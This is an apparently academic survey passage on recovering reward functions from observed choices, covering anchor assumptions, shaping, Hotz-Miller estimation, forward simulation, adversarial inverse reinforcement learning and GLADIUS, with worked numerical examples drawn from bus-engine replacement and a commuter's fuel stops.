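The rewards in all three rows produce exactly the observed behaviour. But in state 2, the reward for $a_1$ is 0.825 lower than the reward for $a_0$ in the first row, 0.423 higher in the second and equal in the third. The agent is indifferent between the two actions there, so any difference in immediate reward must offset a difference in the value of what follows. In the first row, state 1 has the higher value, so $a_1$, which leads there, must have the lower immediate reward. The second row has the opposite pattern because state 1 has the lower value.

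### When the choice of anchor matters

Suppose the environment changes so that both actions lead to state 2. The future is then the same whichever action the agent takes, so only immediate rewards affect its choice. In state 2, the agent would take $a_1$ with probability 0.30 under the first set of rewards and 0.60 under the second. No amount of data from the original environment can show which prediction is right.

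Kang calls the anchor assumption "a normalization, not a restriction", arguing that it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust consider it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards, and possibly wrong predictions, even when the model fits the policy perfectly.

Kang is right about fitting behaviour, because every policy with positive probabilities has exactly one reward function that assigns zero to the anchor. The assumption therefore excludes no such policy, and the observed choices can never contradict it. Rawat and Rust's warning applies when the observer treats the recovered reward as the agent's true reward or uses it to predict behaviour under new transitions.

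The size of the error depends on how the anchor's true reward varies between states. Let $G(s)$ be the discounted total of true rewards that the agent would collect by taking the anchor forever, starting from $s$. An observer who sets the anchor's reward to zero recovers

$$\hat r(s,a)=r(s,a)-G(s)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\,G(s')$$

If the anchor's true reward is $c$ in every state, then $G(s)=c/(1-\beta)$ and the formula reduces to $\hat r(s,a)=r(s,a)-c$. The observer has subtracted the same constant from every reward, which doesn't change any decision under any transitions. An error in the anchor's assumed reward is therefore harmless if it is the same in every state.

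For the commuter, stopping for petrol is a better anchor than driving home, because a stop takes about ten minutes however much fuel is in the tank. Driving home is harmless on a full tank but risks a long wait at the roadside on an almost empty one. An observer who sets the reward of driving home to zero in every state assumes that running out of fuel does no harm. To explain why the commuter stops more often when fuel is low, the observer must then infer that stopping itself is more pleasant on a low tank.

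Suppose the commuter's employer starts filling the tank overnight. With a quarter tank, which is enough to get home, the commuter no longer has a reason to lose ten minutes at the pump. The observer who used the wrong anchor would predict too many stops, having counted part of the benefit of a full tank as enjoyment of the stop when recovering the reward.

In consumer choice, the natural anchor is often buying nothing. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, consider it reasonable in some settings to give this outside option an immediate reward of zero. This is safe, by the formula above, if buying nothing is equally good in every state, but less safe if, for example, some customers have run out of the product and others have plenty at home.

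### Known averages

Instead of the reward of one action, the observer may know the average reward of several. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus assume that a benchmark policy $\nu$ has a known mean reward $g(s)$ in each state:

$$\sum_a\nu(a \mid s)\,r(s,a)=g(s)$$

An anchor action is the special case in which $\nu$ always takes that action. Averaging the formula of Cao and colleagues over $\nu$ gives an equation for the state values:

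$$V(s)=g(s)-\sum_a\nu(a \mid s)\log\pi(a \mid s)+\beta\sum_a\nu(a \mid s)\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

This equation again has a single solution, from which the observer can calculate the rewards as before.

A common choice is to make the rewards in each state add up to zero. In the two-state example, this gives $a_1$ a reward of 0.593 in state 1 and −0.100 in state 2, and gives $a_0$ the negatives of these values. If both actions then lead to state 2, the predicted probability of $a_1$ in state 2 is 0.45. Requiring the rewards to add up to zero treats the actions evenly, but it is still an assumption about the agent that the choice data cannot test.

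The average is more useful when it is measured. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus suggest using a separate dataset of rewards for actions drawn from $\nu$. For example, a firm might have assigned actions at random in a trial and measured the payoffs. The average payoffs would determine every reward in the model, including those of actions whose separate payoffs the firm never reported.

### A second environment

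The observer can also watch the agent under different conditions. Cao and colleagues show that two policies usually determine the reward up to a constant if both come from the same reward but from environments with different transition probabilities or discount factors. The environments must differ enough. To state the condition, let $w$ and $\tilde w$ be functions that attach a number to each state, and mark the second environment's discount factor and transitions with a tilde. The condition is that

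$$w(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\beta\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')\quad\text{for all }s,a$$

holds only if at least one of the two functions is constant. Otherwise, a non-constant shaping of the reward could leave both policies unchanged.

In the two-state example, let the second environment be the one in which both actions lead to state 2, and suppose the rewards in the first row of the table are the true ones. In this environment the agent takes $a_1$ with probability 0.64 in state 1 and 0.30 in state 2. Because both actions have the same future, the log odds equal the reward differences, which are 0.562 and −0.825 before rounding.

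In the original environment, the value of $a_1$ exceeded that of $a_0$ by 1.386 in state 1. The immediate reward accounts for 0.562 of this, so the remaining 0.825 must come from the difference in discounted future value, $0.9\,[V(1)-V(2)]$. State 1 is therefore worth 0.916 more than state 2. From this the observer can calculate that $a_0$ gives the same reward in both states, which the anchor had previously assumed.

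The two environments also let us test whether a single reward explains both policies. If one does, the log odds of $a_1$ in the second environment must be 1.386 higher in state 1 than in state 2.

Two environments that are almost alike give unreliable results, because the observer has to divide a small difference in behaviour by a small difference in conditions, which magnifies any error in the estimated probabilities. Cao and colleagues describe this as the need for a well-conditioned system of equations.

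The agent must also know that its environment has changed and adapt to it. If it keeps its old probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 in the second environment, it passes the test above, since $1.386-0=1.386$. The observer would then conclude that the agent values the two states equally, even if it had only failed to notice the change, and would recover the log-policy reward up to a constant.

Observing two agents can replace observing one agent in two environments if the two agents have the same reward. For example, they could be a patient driver and an impatient one with the same tastes. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9 would take $a_1$ in state 2 with probability 0.39 under the first row of rewards and 0.55 under the second. But an observer who is only starting to learn two people's tastes will find it hard to show that those tastes are the same.

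A deadline can provide the variation within a single environment. Suppose the reward doesn't change over time, and the agent makes a fixed number of decisions with a known payoff at the end. If that payoff is zero, the last choice depends only on immediate rewards, so its log odds give the reward differences. The choice before it also depends on which state the agent prefers to be in for the last one. In the two-state example, these two choices determine all the rewards up to a constant.

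In 2021, Kim and colleagues analysed problems with deadlines where actions have deterministic outcomes, and Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random outcomes. The reward can be recovered only if the agent's actions can reach every state and vary enough in how long they keep the agent in each. The observer also has to see many complete runs, because the policy is different at every step before the deadline.

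### Rewards that depend only on the state

A further option is to assume that the reward depends on the state but not on the action. In a board game, for example, a player might care only about the position. Two actions in the same state then have the same immediate reward, so any difference in their values comes from where they lead:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)}=\beta\sum_{s'}\big[p(s' \mid s,a)-p(s' \mid s,b)\big]V(s')$$

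Unlike an anchor, this assumption can conflict with the observed policy. In the two-state example, $a_1$ leads to state 1 and $a_0$ to state 2 from either state, so a state-only reward would require the same log odds in both. The actual log odds are 1.386 and 0, so no state-only reward fits.

Even when one state-only reward fits, others may fit equally well. Suppose an agent's decisions alternate between mornings and evenings. Adding 1 to the reward of every morning state and subtracting $1/\beta$ from that of every evening state leaves behaviour unchanged, because each evening's discounted loss cancels the gain from the morning before it.

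Cao and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. They call two states linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if both are linked to a third state. If each action's outcome is certain and a state-only reward fits, the observer can recover that reward up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. The example fails this condition because morning states and evening states never share a predecessor.

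Linking is not enough when outcomes are random. Suppose two actions can each lead to any of three states. Many sets of values for those states give the two actions the same difference in expected value, so choices between the actions cannot show which set is correct. Cao and colleagues show that linking is sufficient if, in each state, the number of actions with linearly independent transition probabilities is at least the number of possible next states.

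### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

In 2018 Fu, Luo and Levine built the idea of a state-only reward into a method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. It trains a policy and a classifier against each other. The classifier looks at a single step, from $s$ through $a$ to $s'$, and estimates the probability $D$ that it came from the expert rather than from the policy:

$$D=\frac{1}{1+\pi(a \mid s)\,e^{-f}},\qquad f=g(s)+\beta h(s')-h(s)$$

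Here $g$ is meant to become the reward and $h$ the potential. Including $\pi(a \mid s)$ accounts for actions the policy may take often for reasons unrelated to the expert.

Training alternates between two updates. The method first adjusts $g$ and $h$ so that the classifier better distinguishes expert steps from generated ones. It then adjusts the policy to maximise $f$ plus an entropy bonus, which makes the generated steps more like the expert's. Neither update requires an explicit model of the transition probabilities.

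If training succeeds completely, the policy matches the expert's and the classifier can only guess, so $D=\tfrac12$ at every step. This requires $\exp f$ to equal $\pi(a \mid s)$, and therefore

$$f(s,a,s')=\log\pi(a \mid s)$$

This is the expert's soft advantage. Kang points out that Hotz-Miller inversion extracts the same information from the choice probabilities, so training the policy against a classifier gives no further information about the reward. Restricting $g$ to states separates the reward from the potential. If $g$ could also depend on the action, any $h$ would fit with a suitable $g$.

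Kang proves that the method then recovers the true reward up to a constant under four conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, actions must have certain outcomes, all states must be linked and reachable, and training must reach the exact solution. To see why, let $\delta(s)$ and $\Delta(s)$ be the errors in $g$ and $h$, with the true state value as the target for $h$. Every step must satisfy

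$$\delta(s)-\Delta(s)+\beta\,\Delta(s')=0$$

Two states that the agent can reach from the same $s$ must therefore have the same $\Delta$. Since all states are linked, $\Delta$ is the same everywhere, so by the equation $\delta$ is constant too.

When outcomes are random, $f$ varies with the next state but the log probability of the action does not, so an exact match may be impossible. Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024) replaced $h(s')$ with an estimate of its expected value. Kang accepts that this removes the mismatch but notes that the observer still needs transitions varied enough to rule out other rewards.

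Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning has produced rewards that work in new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. The robot learned to crawl using the reward from this method. A rival adversarial method, which learns to imitate the expert without separating out a reward, failed completely. The reward carried over to one changed body, but a reward can be good enough for learning a new gait without being correct everywhere.

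According to Rawat and Rust, economic decisions rarely meet the state-only condition because actions usually have costs of their own. Zurcher, for example, pays for a new engine only if he replaces the old one. In a 2026 study of readers of serialised fiction, Lee and colleagues therefore combined the adversarial method with an anchor, the option to leave a story, which readers can do at any point. They set the reward for leaving to zero and assumed that leaving had no later consequences.

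The anchor let Lee and colleagues make the reward depend on both the action and the text of each chapter. They used this reward to predict the effects of different pricing schemes and found that free access to weaker episodes can increase later purchases by readers willing to pay a lot. The anchor is sound if leaving is equally good at every point in the story, but that assumption would fail for a reader who hates to stop at a cliffhanger.

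### Predictions that need no anchor

Some questions, such as Rust's question about how Zurcher would respond to a higher engine price, have the same answer for every reward that fits. If the price rises by a known amount, the reward for replacing an engine falls by that amount in every state, and the transitions stay the same. Two rewards that differed by a potential still differ by the same potential after the change, so they predict the same new behaviour. Given the discount factor and the value of $\sigma$ in dollars, even the log-policy reward gives the correct answer.

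Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus show that the same holds when someone removes actions or the agent's temperature changes. The table shows each kind of change applied to the three rewards of the two-state example.

| Change | Predicted probability | $a_0$ pays zero | $a_1$ pays zero | Log-policy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ pays 2 more in state 2 | $a_1$ in state 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
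| $a_0$ is unavailable in state 2 | $a_1$ in state 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| $\sigma$ doubles | $a_1$ in state 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| $\beta$ falls to 0.5 | $a_1$ in state 2 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Both actions lead to state 2 | $a_1$ in state 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the agent can no longer stay in state 2, which makes that state less attractive. The agent therefore takes $a_1$ more often in state 1, to avoid leaving state 1.

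Shaping also preserves the differences in total reward between policies, because it changes every policy's total by the same amount, the potential of the starting state. For example, starting from state 1, always taking $a_1$ gives a total of 5.616 under the first reward, 0 under the second and −2.231 under the log-policy reward. Always taking $a_0$ gives 0, −5.616 and −7.848. The difference is 5.616 in every case, up to rounding. An observer can therefore tell how much more the agent values one policy than another without knowing whether $a_1$ gives a higher reward than $a_0$ in state 2.

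These results depend on keeping the original transitions and discount factor, because the potential cancels only under those. If the transitions change from $p$ to $\lambda$, a reward shaped under $p$ contains the extra term

$$\beta\sum_{s'}\big[\lambda(s' \mid s,a)-p(s' \mid s,a)\big]\Phi(s')$$

which can differ between actions. In the last row of the table, moving $a_1$'s destination from state 1 to state 2 creates an extra 1.248 in favour of $a_1$ under the second reward compared with the first. That is the whole difference between −0.825 and 0.423.

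These predictions also assume that the table of rewards stays the same. The commuter's reward for driving home on an almost empty tank is an average over arriving safely and running dry. If a new road makes the trip shorter, the average changes along with the transitions. The observer then needs the reward for each outcome, but choices made under a single set of transitions reveal at most the average.

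Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues studied in 2021 which predictions are robust in this sense. Rawat and Rust report their conclusion that predicted behaviour and welfare can depend on the identifying assumption, but that important classes of predictions do not. For Zurcher, the predicted response to a $500 tax on engines is robust. The predicted response to a new engine that wears out half as fast depends on what the observer assumed about the anchor, because that engine changes how mileage and condition develop after each decision.

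## Estimating the differences from finite data

An observer with a limited record of choices has to estimate the choice probabilities before inverting them. The logarithm in the inversion magnifies errors in small probabilities, so most of the error in the estimated differences comes from rare actions. Rewards and values are again in units of the temperature, so $\sigma=1$.

### Counting choices

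Suppose the observer sees an agent, or several identical agents, in state $s$ on $n$ occasions (a later section covers mixed populations). The simplest estimate of $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the share of those occasions on which the agent took $a$. The estimated value difference between two actions is then the logarithm of the ratio of their counts.

An error in a probability changes its logarithm by roughly the error divided by the probability. Adding up the errors for two actions gives

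$$\operatorname{Var}\left[\log\frac{\hat\pi(a \mid s)}{\hat\pi(b \mid s)}\right]\approx\frac1n\left(\frac{1}{\pi(a \mid s)}+\frac{1}{\pi(b \mid s)}\right)$$

The expected count of $a$ is $n\,\pi(a \mid s)$, so the variance is the sum of the reciprocals of the expected counts of $a$ and $b$. Precision therefore depends mostly on how often the rarer action appears.

| Probabilities | True difference | Standard error, 100 visits | Visits needed for a standard error of 0.1 | Chance that the rarer action never appears in 100 visits |
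|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 400 | Almost 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.386 | 0.25 | 625 | Almost 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 2.944 | 0.46 | 2,105 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 4.595 | 1.01 | 10,101 | 37% |

For Zurcher's very old engines, with a replacement probability of 7.5 per cent, 100 monthly observations would give a standard error of 0.38 for the value difference. That is about $310, compared with a difference of roughly $2,030 in favour of keeping the engine.

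In the last row of the table, the standard error is only a rough guide because the estimated difference is infinite in 37 per cent of samples. Discarding those samples biases the estimate downward. In the remaining samples, the estimate equals the true value of 4.595 if the rare action appears once in 100 visits and is lower if it appears more often. The average across these samples is 4.24.

If an action never appears in 100 visits, its probability is below 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, so the common action's value is higher by at least 3.49. But the bound for agents with a quadratic bonus requires the probability to be exactly zero, which no finite sample can show.

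### Smoothing and classifiers

One remedy is to add half an observation to each count. With 100 visits and a true probability of 0.01, the estimated difference is then always finite and averages 4.43, a little below the true value. The correction pulls the estimate towards zero, which distorts the estimate more in states with few visits. A state with no visits gets a difference of zero, as if the agent had been observed taking both actions equally often.

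Another remedy is to use data from similar states. A kernel estimator replaces the frequency in each state with a weighted average of frequencies in nearby states. This reduces noise, but it also reduces real differences between neighbouring states. The observer has to choose how far to average.

With many state variables, the observer can train a classifier, such as a neural network, to predict the action from the state. The usual training score is the average log probability that the classifier assigns to the observed actions. A classifier can score very well and still give large errors in the value differences for rarely chosen actions. Suppose an action has a true probability of 0.001 and the classifier gives it 0.01. This lowers the score by the same amount as predicting 0.558 when the true probability is 0.5, but the error in the value difference is 2.31 in the first case and only 0.23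 in the second.

### The two-step estimator

The observer can combine information from all states to recover the reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a)=\theta\cdot x(s,a)$, with unknown weights $\theta$. For Zurcher, the weights might be the cost of a replacement and the extra operating cost per mile. Hotz and Miller's approach estimates the weights in two steps.

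The first step estimates the choice probabilities and the transition probabilities from the data. The second starts from the value of a state under the observed policy:

$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a \mid s)\Big[\theta\cdot x(s,a)-\log\pi(a \mid s)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

With the estimated probabilities filled in, this is a system of linear equations, one per state. Its solution has the form $V(s)=\theta\cdot X(s)+E(s)$, where $X(s)$ is the discounted total of each feature that the agent will collect from $s$ onwards, and $E(s)$ is the discounted total of entropy. Neither depends on $\theta$. The action values are then

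$$Q(s,a)=\theta\cdot\Big[x(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\,X(s')\Big]+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\,E(s')$$

The observer calculates the bracket and the last term once, then fits $\theta$ with an ordinary logit, as for a single choice. Rust's method instead solves the Bellman equation repeatedly.

In the two-state example of earlier sections, let $a_0$ pay zero and let $a_1$ pay $\theta_1$ in state 1 and $\theta_2$ in state 2. With the observed probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the second step gives these log odds of $a_1$:

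$$\text{State 1: }1.986\,\theta_1-0.616\,\theta_2-0.238\qquad\text{State 2: }0.986\,\theta_1+0.384\,\theta_2-0.238$$

Setting them equal to the observed 1.386 and 0 gives $\theta_1=0.562$ and $\theta_2=-0.825$, the rewards found earlier with $a_0$ as the anchor.

In this calculation, sampling errors in one state can affect the estimates in another. With 100 visits to each state and known transitions, the standard error in state 2 is 0.20 for the value difference but 0.34 for the reward, because the reward estimate also depends on the estimated value of state 1. In state 1, the standard error is 0.25 for the value difference but only 0.11 for the reward, because errors in the current choice probabilities partly cancel errors in the estimated future value.

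When there are fewer parameters than states, the logit averages out much of the noise. For Zurcher, two cost parameters have to fit 90 mileage bands. The logit can also use a band in which he never replaced an engine, because it predicts his choices instead of taking the logarithm of their ratio. The estimated entropy stays finite in such a band, since $-\pi\log\pi$ goes to zero as $\pi$ does.

### Actions that shorten the future

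The linear system still has one equation per state, which is too many when the state is a couple's whole history of births. Because sterilisation is a terminal action, Hotz and Miller needed only next year's choice probabilities and avoided solving the system.

An action that resets the state works in a similar way. Replacing an engine has the same value at every mileage, apart from the shock, because it always leads to a new engine. Next month's state value equals the value of replacing then, minus the log probability of replacing. The value of replacing is the same whether Zurcher keeps or replaces the engine today, so it cancels:

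$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{keep} \mid s)}{\pi(\text{replace} \mid s)}=r(s,\text{keep})-r(\text{replace})+\beta\Big[\log\pi(\text{replace} \mid \text{new})-\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,\text{keep})\log\pi(\text{replace} \mid s')\Big]$$

The formula now involves only one month of the future. Its drawback is that it contains the log probability of replacing a new engine, which may be the rarest event in the data. If that probability is 0.0003, the data will show one such replacement in about 3,300 months of new engines.

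### Forward simulation

Many problems have no such action. In a model by Sanders, for example, women choose each year whether to work and whether to accept welfare benefits, and they can reverse either choice later. Hotz and colleagues developed forward simulation for these cases. For each observed choice and each action available at the time, the computer draws a next state from the estimated transition probabilities, then an action from the estimated choice probabilities, then another state, and so on. It adds up the discounted features and the average shocks along the path.

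One simulated path gives a very noisy estimate of the future value, but the noise has mean zero and enters the estimating equations linearly, so it averages out over the sample. Drawing $S$ paths instead of one divides the simulation variance by $S$ but doesn't reduce the variance from estimating the probabilities. The paths don't depend on $\theta$, so the same ones can be used for every trial value.

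If the problem has no final period, the researcher can stop each path when later payoffs hardly count. At $\beta=0.9$, a payoff 50 steps ahead has a weight of 0.005. Hotz and colleagues also propose stopping when the path first returns to its starting state and repeating that cycle forever. In general this does not give the correct value on average, though they state that it does, because the time between returns varies from one cycle to the next. Suppose an agent earns 1 each time it returns to a state, and each return takes one or nine steps with equal probability. At $\beta=0.9$ the true value is 1.81, while the repeated cycles average 4.82.

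Their simulations of Rust's bus problem used the 50-step version. They generated 100 samples of 10,000 monthly observations each and regressed the log ratios of the choice probabilities on the simulated costs. In one set-up, replacing an engine cost 8, and the monthly probability of replacement stayed below 1 per cent until the fortieth of 90 mileage bands. In the other, it cost 2, and managers replaced engines so often that few buses got past the twentieth band. The table shows the average estimate of one parameter from each set-up.

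| Treatment of the choice probabilities | Replacement cost when replacements are rare (true value 8) | Operating cost when high mileages are rare (true value 0.09) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, solving the full problem | 8.04 | 0.091 |
| Raw frequencies, omitting bands without replacements | 6.51 | 0.071 |
| True probabilities in the log ratios | 7.97 | 0.057 |
| Kernel smoothing (bandwidth 0.01) | 7.50 | 0.046 |
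| Correction added to the counts | 6.30 | 0.019 |
| Raw frequencies, omitting sparse bands | Not tried | 0.080 |

When replacements are rare, putting the true probabilities into the log ratios removes almost all the bias, even though the simulated futures still use estimated ones. The bias therefore comes mainly from the inversion. The count correction does badly because an average band has only about 110 observations. If none of them is a replacement, the correction gives odds of about 220 to 1 against replacing, while the true odds at the lowest mileages are over 3,000 to 1.

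Kernel smoothing helped in the first set-up but hurt in the second, where it filled nearly empty bands with estimates from elsewhere. Omitting those bands worked better. Even the true probabilities gave a poor result in the second set-up, which Hotz and colleagues attribute to including bands in which no replacements had occurred. With 50,000 observations, the estimate from raw frequencies in the first set-up rose from 6.51 to 7.58, so the bias shrinks slowly as the sample grows.

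### Iterating towards maximum likelihood

The logit in the second step produces new choice probabilities, which are usually better than the raw frequencies because the model constrains them. In *Swapping the Nested Fixed Point Algorithm* (2002), Aguirregabiria and Mira use these to recalculate future values, fit $\theta$ again and repeat, a procedure called the nested pseudo-likelihood method. A single round is a version of Hotz and Miller's estimator. If the rounds converge to the best-fitting solution, the result is Rust's maximum likelihood estimate.

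The method works well because a soft-optimal policy maximises the state value $V(s)$. Near a smooth maximum, a small change in the policy lowers the value by much less than the size of the change. If the observer in the two-state example estimates the probability of $a_1$ in state 1 as 0.75 instead of 0.8, the anchor formula understates the value of state 1 relative to state 2 by 0.223. Averaging over both actions with the true rewards, as in the two-step estimator, understates it by only 0.010. The logit formula then gives a probability of 0.799, so one round removes nearly all of the error in the estimated probability.

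Aguirregabiria and Mira proved that in large samples every round gives an estimator with the same distribution as maximum likelihood. More rounds therefore help by improving accuracy in smaller samples, but they take more computation. Iteration is most useful when the raw frequencies are poor, but it also relies more on the assumed form of the reward. If that form is wrong, the new probabilities will be wrong even in states with plenty of data.

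### Choice probabilities in inverse reinforcement learning

Like Rust's method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is computationally demanding because it solves a decision problem after every adjustment of the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (Sharma, Kitani and Groeger, 2017) brought the two-step approach to this field. Its algorithm estimates the policy by counting and inverts the matrix of the linear system once. It then adjusts the reward until the predicted behaviour matches the demonstrations. The algorithm requires known transition probabilities.

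They compared it with the maximum-entropy method on square grids where an agent tries to reach a target while wind sometimes blows it off course.

| Grid | Maximum entropy, seconds | Choice probabilities, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 584 | 271 |
| 64 × 64 | 1,813 | 552 |
| 128 × 128 | 15,062 | 3,119 |

On a task where a neural network represented the reward, the new method was four to six times as fast. Its advantage also grew with the discount factor, because repeatedly solving the agent's problem takes longer when the agent is more patient.

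Despite this saving, the new method needed more data than maximum entropy. On a 16 × 16 grid with rewards assigned to blocks of cells, it needed more than 60 demonstrations to match the expert, while maximum entropy came close with fewer. On the neural-network task, the new method needed about 40 demonstrations and maximum entropy about 20. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the new method's use of counts. It estimates each state's choice frequencies only from visits to that state, whereas maximum entropy uses the reward model to share information between states from the start.

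### Learning from observed next states

Estimating transition probabilities can be harder than estimating the policy. With ten state variables of 20 values each, almost none of the roughly $10^{13}$ states will appear in the data twice. But each record of a state, an action and the next state is a random draw from the transition probabilities, and several recent methods use these draws directly.

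Adusumilli and Eckardt, in work that first appeared in 2019, adapted temporal-difference learning, a standard technique for learning values from consecutive steps. Let $X(s,a)$ be the discounted total of a feature in all steps after the current one. It satisfies

$$X(s,a)=\beta\,E\big[x(s',a')+X(s',a')\big]$$

The data contain the next state $s'$ and the next action $a'$, so the observer can fit $X$ without a transition model. One method writes $X$ as a weighted sum of basis functions, such as powers of the mileage, and solves a linear system with one equation per basis function instead of one per state. Another method starts with a guess at $X$, regresses the right-hand side on the current state and action, and repeats with the fitted $X$. After doing the same for the entropy terms, the observer fits the reward parameters by a logit as before. In states with little data, the estimates depend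 on how the basis functions or the regression extrapolate.

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, warn that the repeated regressions may diverge with flexible functions such as neural networks, even with unlimited data. The linear version converges, but only to the best answer its basis functions allow.

### GLADIUS

Kang and colleagues propose a method called GLADIUS, which fits a neural network for $Q$ in a single optimisation. For each observed step, the loss is

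$$-\log\pi_Q(a \mid s)+\mathbf 1\{a=a_0\}\Big[\big(r(s,a_0)+\beta V_Q(s')-Q(s,a_0)\big)^2-\beta^2\big(V_Q(s')-\zeta(s,a_0)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\pi_Q$ and $V_Q$ are the softmax policy and log-sum value that follow from $Q$, and $a_0$ is the anchor action. The first term makes the network reproduce the observed choices, which determines the value differences. The squared error in the Bellman equation for the anchor determines the levels.

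The last term corrects for randomness in the next state. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, and $\beta=0.9$. Even if $Q$ is exactly right, the squared error averages 20.25, because no single value of $Q(s,a)$ can match both outcomes. Minimising this error would bias the network towards values for the two states that are too close together. A second network, $\zeta$, therefore learns to predict $V_Q(s')$ from the current state and action, and the loss subtracts the part of the squared error that is due to chance. The reward is then $Q(s,a)-\beta\,\zeta(s,a)$, so the method does not need the transition probabilities.

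Kang and colleagues prove that the root-mean-square error in $Q$ from sampling shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, provided that the networks can represent the true $Q$ and are flexible enough at the observed points. They tested GLADIUS on simulated buses with 20 mileage levels and $\beta=0.95$, following each bus for 100 periods. The table gives the average percentage error in the reward. Rust's method had an advantage because it was given the true transition probabilities and the linear form of the costs. SAmQ groups similar states together, and behavioural cloning fits only the policy.

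| Buses | GLADIUS | Rust's method | SAmQ | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.44 | 3.62 | 4.92 | 80.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 1.55 | 72.17 |
| 5,000 | 0.12 | 0.40 | Ran out of memory | 46.45 |

The large errors of behavioural cloning are no surprise, since a policy alone cannot determine the reward. The comparison with Rust's method is more interesting, but it depends on where the test measures the error. The percentages are averages over the states and actions in the data, and most buses stay at low mileage. Estimates for individual mileages, from the runs with 1,000 buses, show a different pattern:

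| Mileage | Visits | True reward for keeping the engine | GLADIUS | Rust's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,994 | −1 | −1.000 | −1.012 |
| 5 | 274 | −5 | −4.966 | −5.058 |
| 8 | 1 | −8 | −7.633 | −8.093 |
| 10 | 0 | −10 | −9.361 | −10.117 |

At a mileage that no bus reached, GLADIUS is off by 6.4 per cent and Rust's method by 1.2 per cent. Rust's method assumes linear costs, which helps it extrapolate to mileages without data, while GLADIUS uses a neural network without that assumption. An observer needs estimates at these high mileages to predict what would happen if replacements became much more expensive.

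GLADIUS handles irrelevant variables well. When Kang and colleagues added five state variables that affected nothing, its error with 1,000 buses was 2.51 per cent, against 2.77 per cent for SAmQ, which could not run with 20 or more. With 100 such variables, the error of GLADIUS rose to 11.35 per cent. The loss function is still a weakness, because only steps with the anchor action directly inform the levels of $Q$. If the agent takes the anchor on 1 per cent of steps, the other 99 per cent of the data do not directly inform those levels.

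### Classification and a few regressions

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, van der Laan and colleagues separate the two tasks that GLADIUS combines. They first estimate the log policy with a classifier. They then use a series of regressions to find the state values that give the reward its assumed average, such as zero for an anchor action or zero across all actions. Each regression predicts the current estimate of the next state's value from the present state and action, and the prediction then updates the estimated state values. The method works with any standard classification and regression software and needs no transition model.

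The error comes mainly from the log policy and the starting guess. Errors in the log policy recur in every future step, so they can grow by a factor of up to $1/(1-\beta)$, which is 33 at $\beta=0.97$. The error of the starting guess shrinks by a factor of $\beta$ in each round. Van der Laan and colleagues say that the number of rounds need only grow with the logarithm of the sample size, but that number can still be large for a patient agent. At $\beta=0.97$, reducing the initial error to a hundredth takes about 151 rounds. Their proof uses fresh data for each round, so with 10,000 observations, half of them reserved for the classifier, each regression would have about 33 observations.

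The guarantee also requires the data to cover every action in the assumed average, in all the states where it matters. An anchor action that the agent rarely takes would violate this requirement in practice.

The experiments compare the method with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on three small grids at $\beta=0.97$. On an 8 × 8 grid whose rewards both methods could represent, the table lists errors in the value differences of 0.017 for the new method and 0.27 for maximum entropy. The text gives 0.0086 and 0.108, but the ranking is the same. On a harder grid with nonlinear rewards, the table lists errors of 0.23 and 0.83, but the maximum-entropy method could fit only linear rewards.

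The experiments show that a good classifier recovers value differences well, but they do not show how accurately the regressions recover rewards from observed next states. This is because the new method's formulas make the estimated value differences equal to differences between the classifier's log probabilities, whatever the regressions return, and because all the methods used the true transition probabilities.

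### Correcting the bias

A classifier usually smooths its predictions, and the resulting bias can be larger than the sampling error. An ordinary confidence interval would then miss the true value too often. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan and colleagues add a correction that compares the classifier's predictions with the actions the agent took.

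The simplest case is the average value difference between $a$ and $b$ over the observed states. Applied to it, their general formula averages the following quantity over the data:

$$\log\frac{\hat\pi(a \mid s)}{\hat\pi(b \mid s)}+\frac{\mathbf 1\{\text{agent took }a\}}{\hat\pi(a \mid s)}-\frac{\mathbf 1\{\text{agent took }b\}}{\hat\pi(b \mid s)}$$

If the classifier's probabilities are correct, the last two terms cancel on average. Suppose instead that the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 but the classifier gives 0.7 and 0.3. The logarithm alone gives 0.847, while the true difference is 1.386. The correction adds 0.476 on average, for a total of 1.323. It removes most of the bias because the remaining error depends on the square of the classifier's error.

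The classifier's error can therefore shrink fairly slowly. If it shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, its square shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, the rate of ordinary sampling error, and standard confidence intervals become valid in large samples. The observer fits the classifier on separate data so that it isn't evaluated on the data used to train it.

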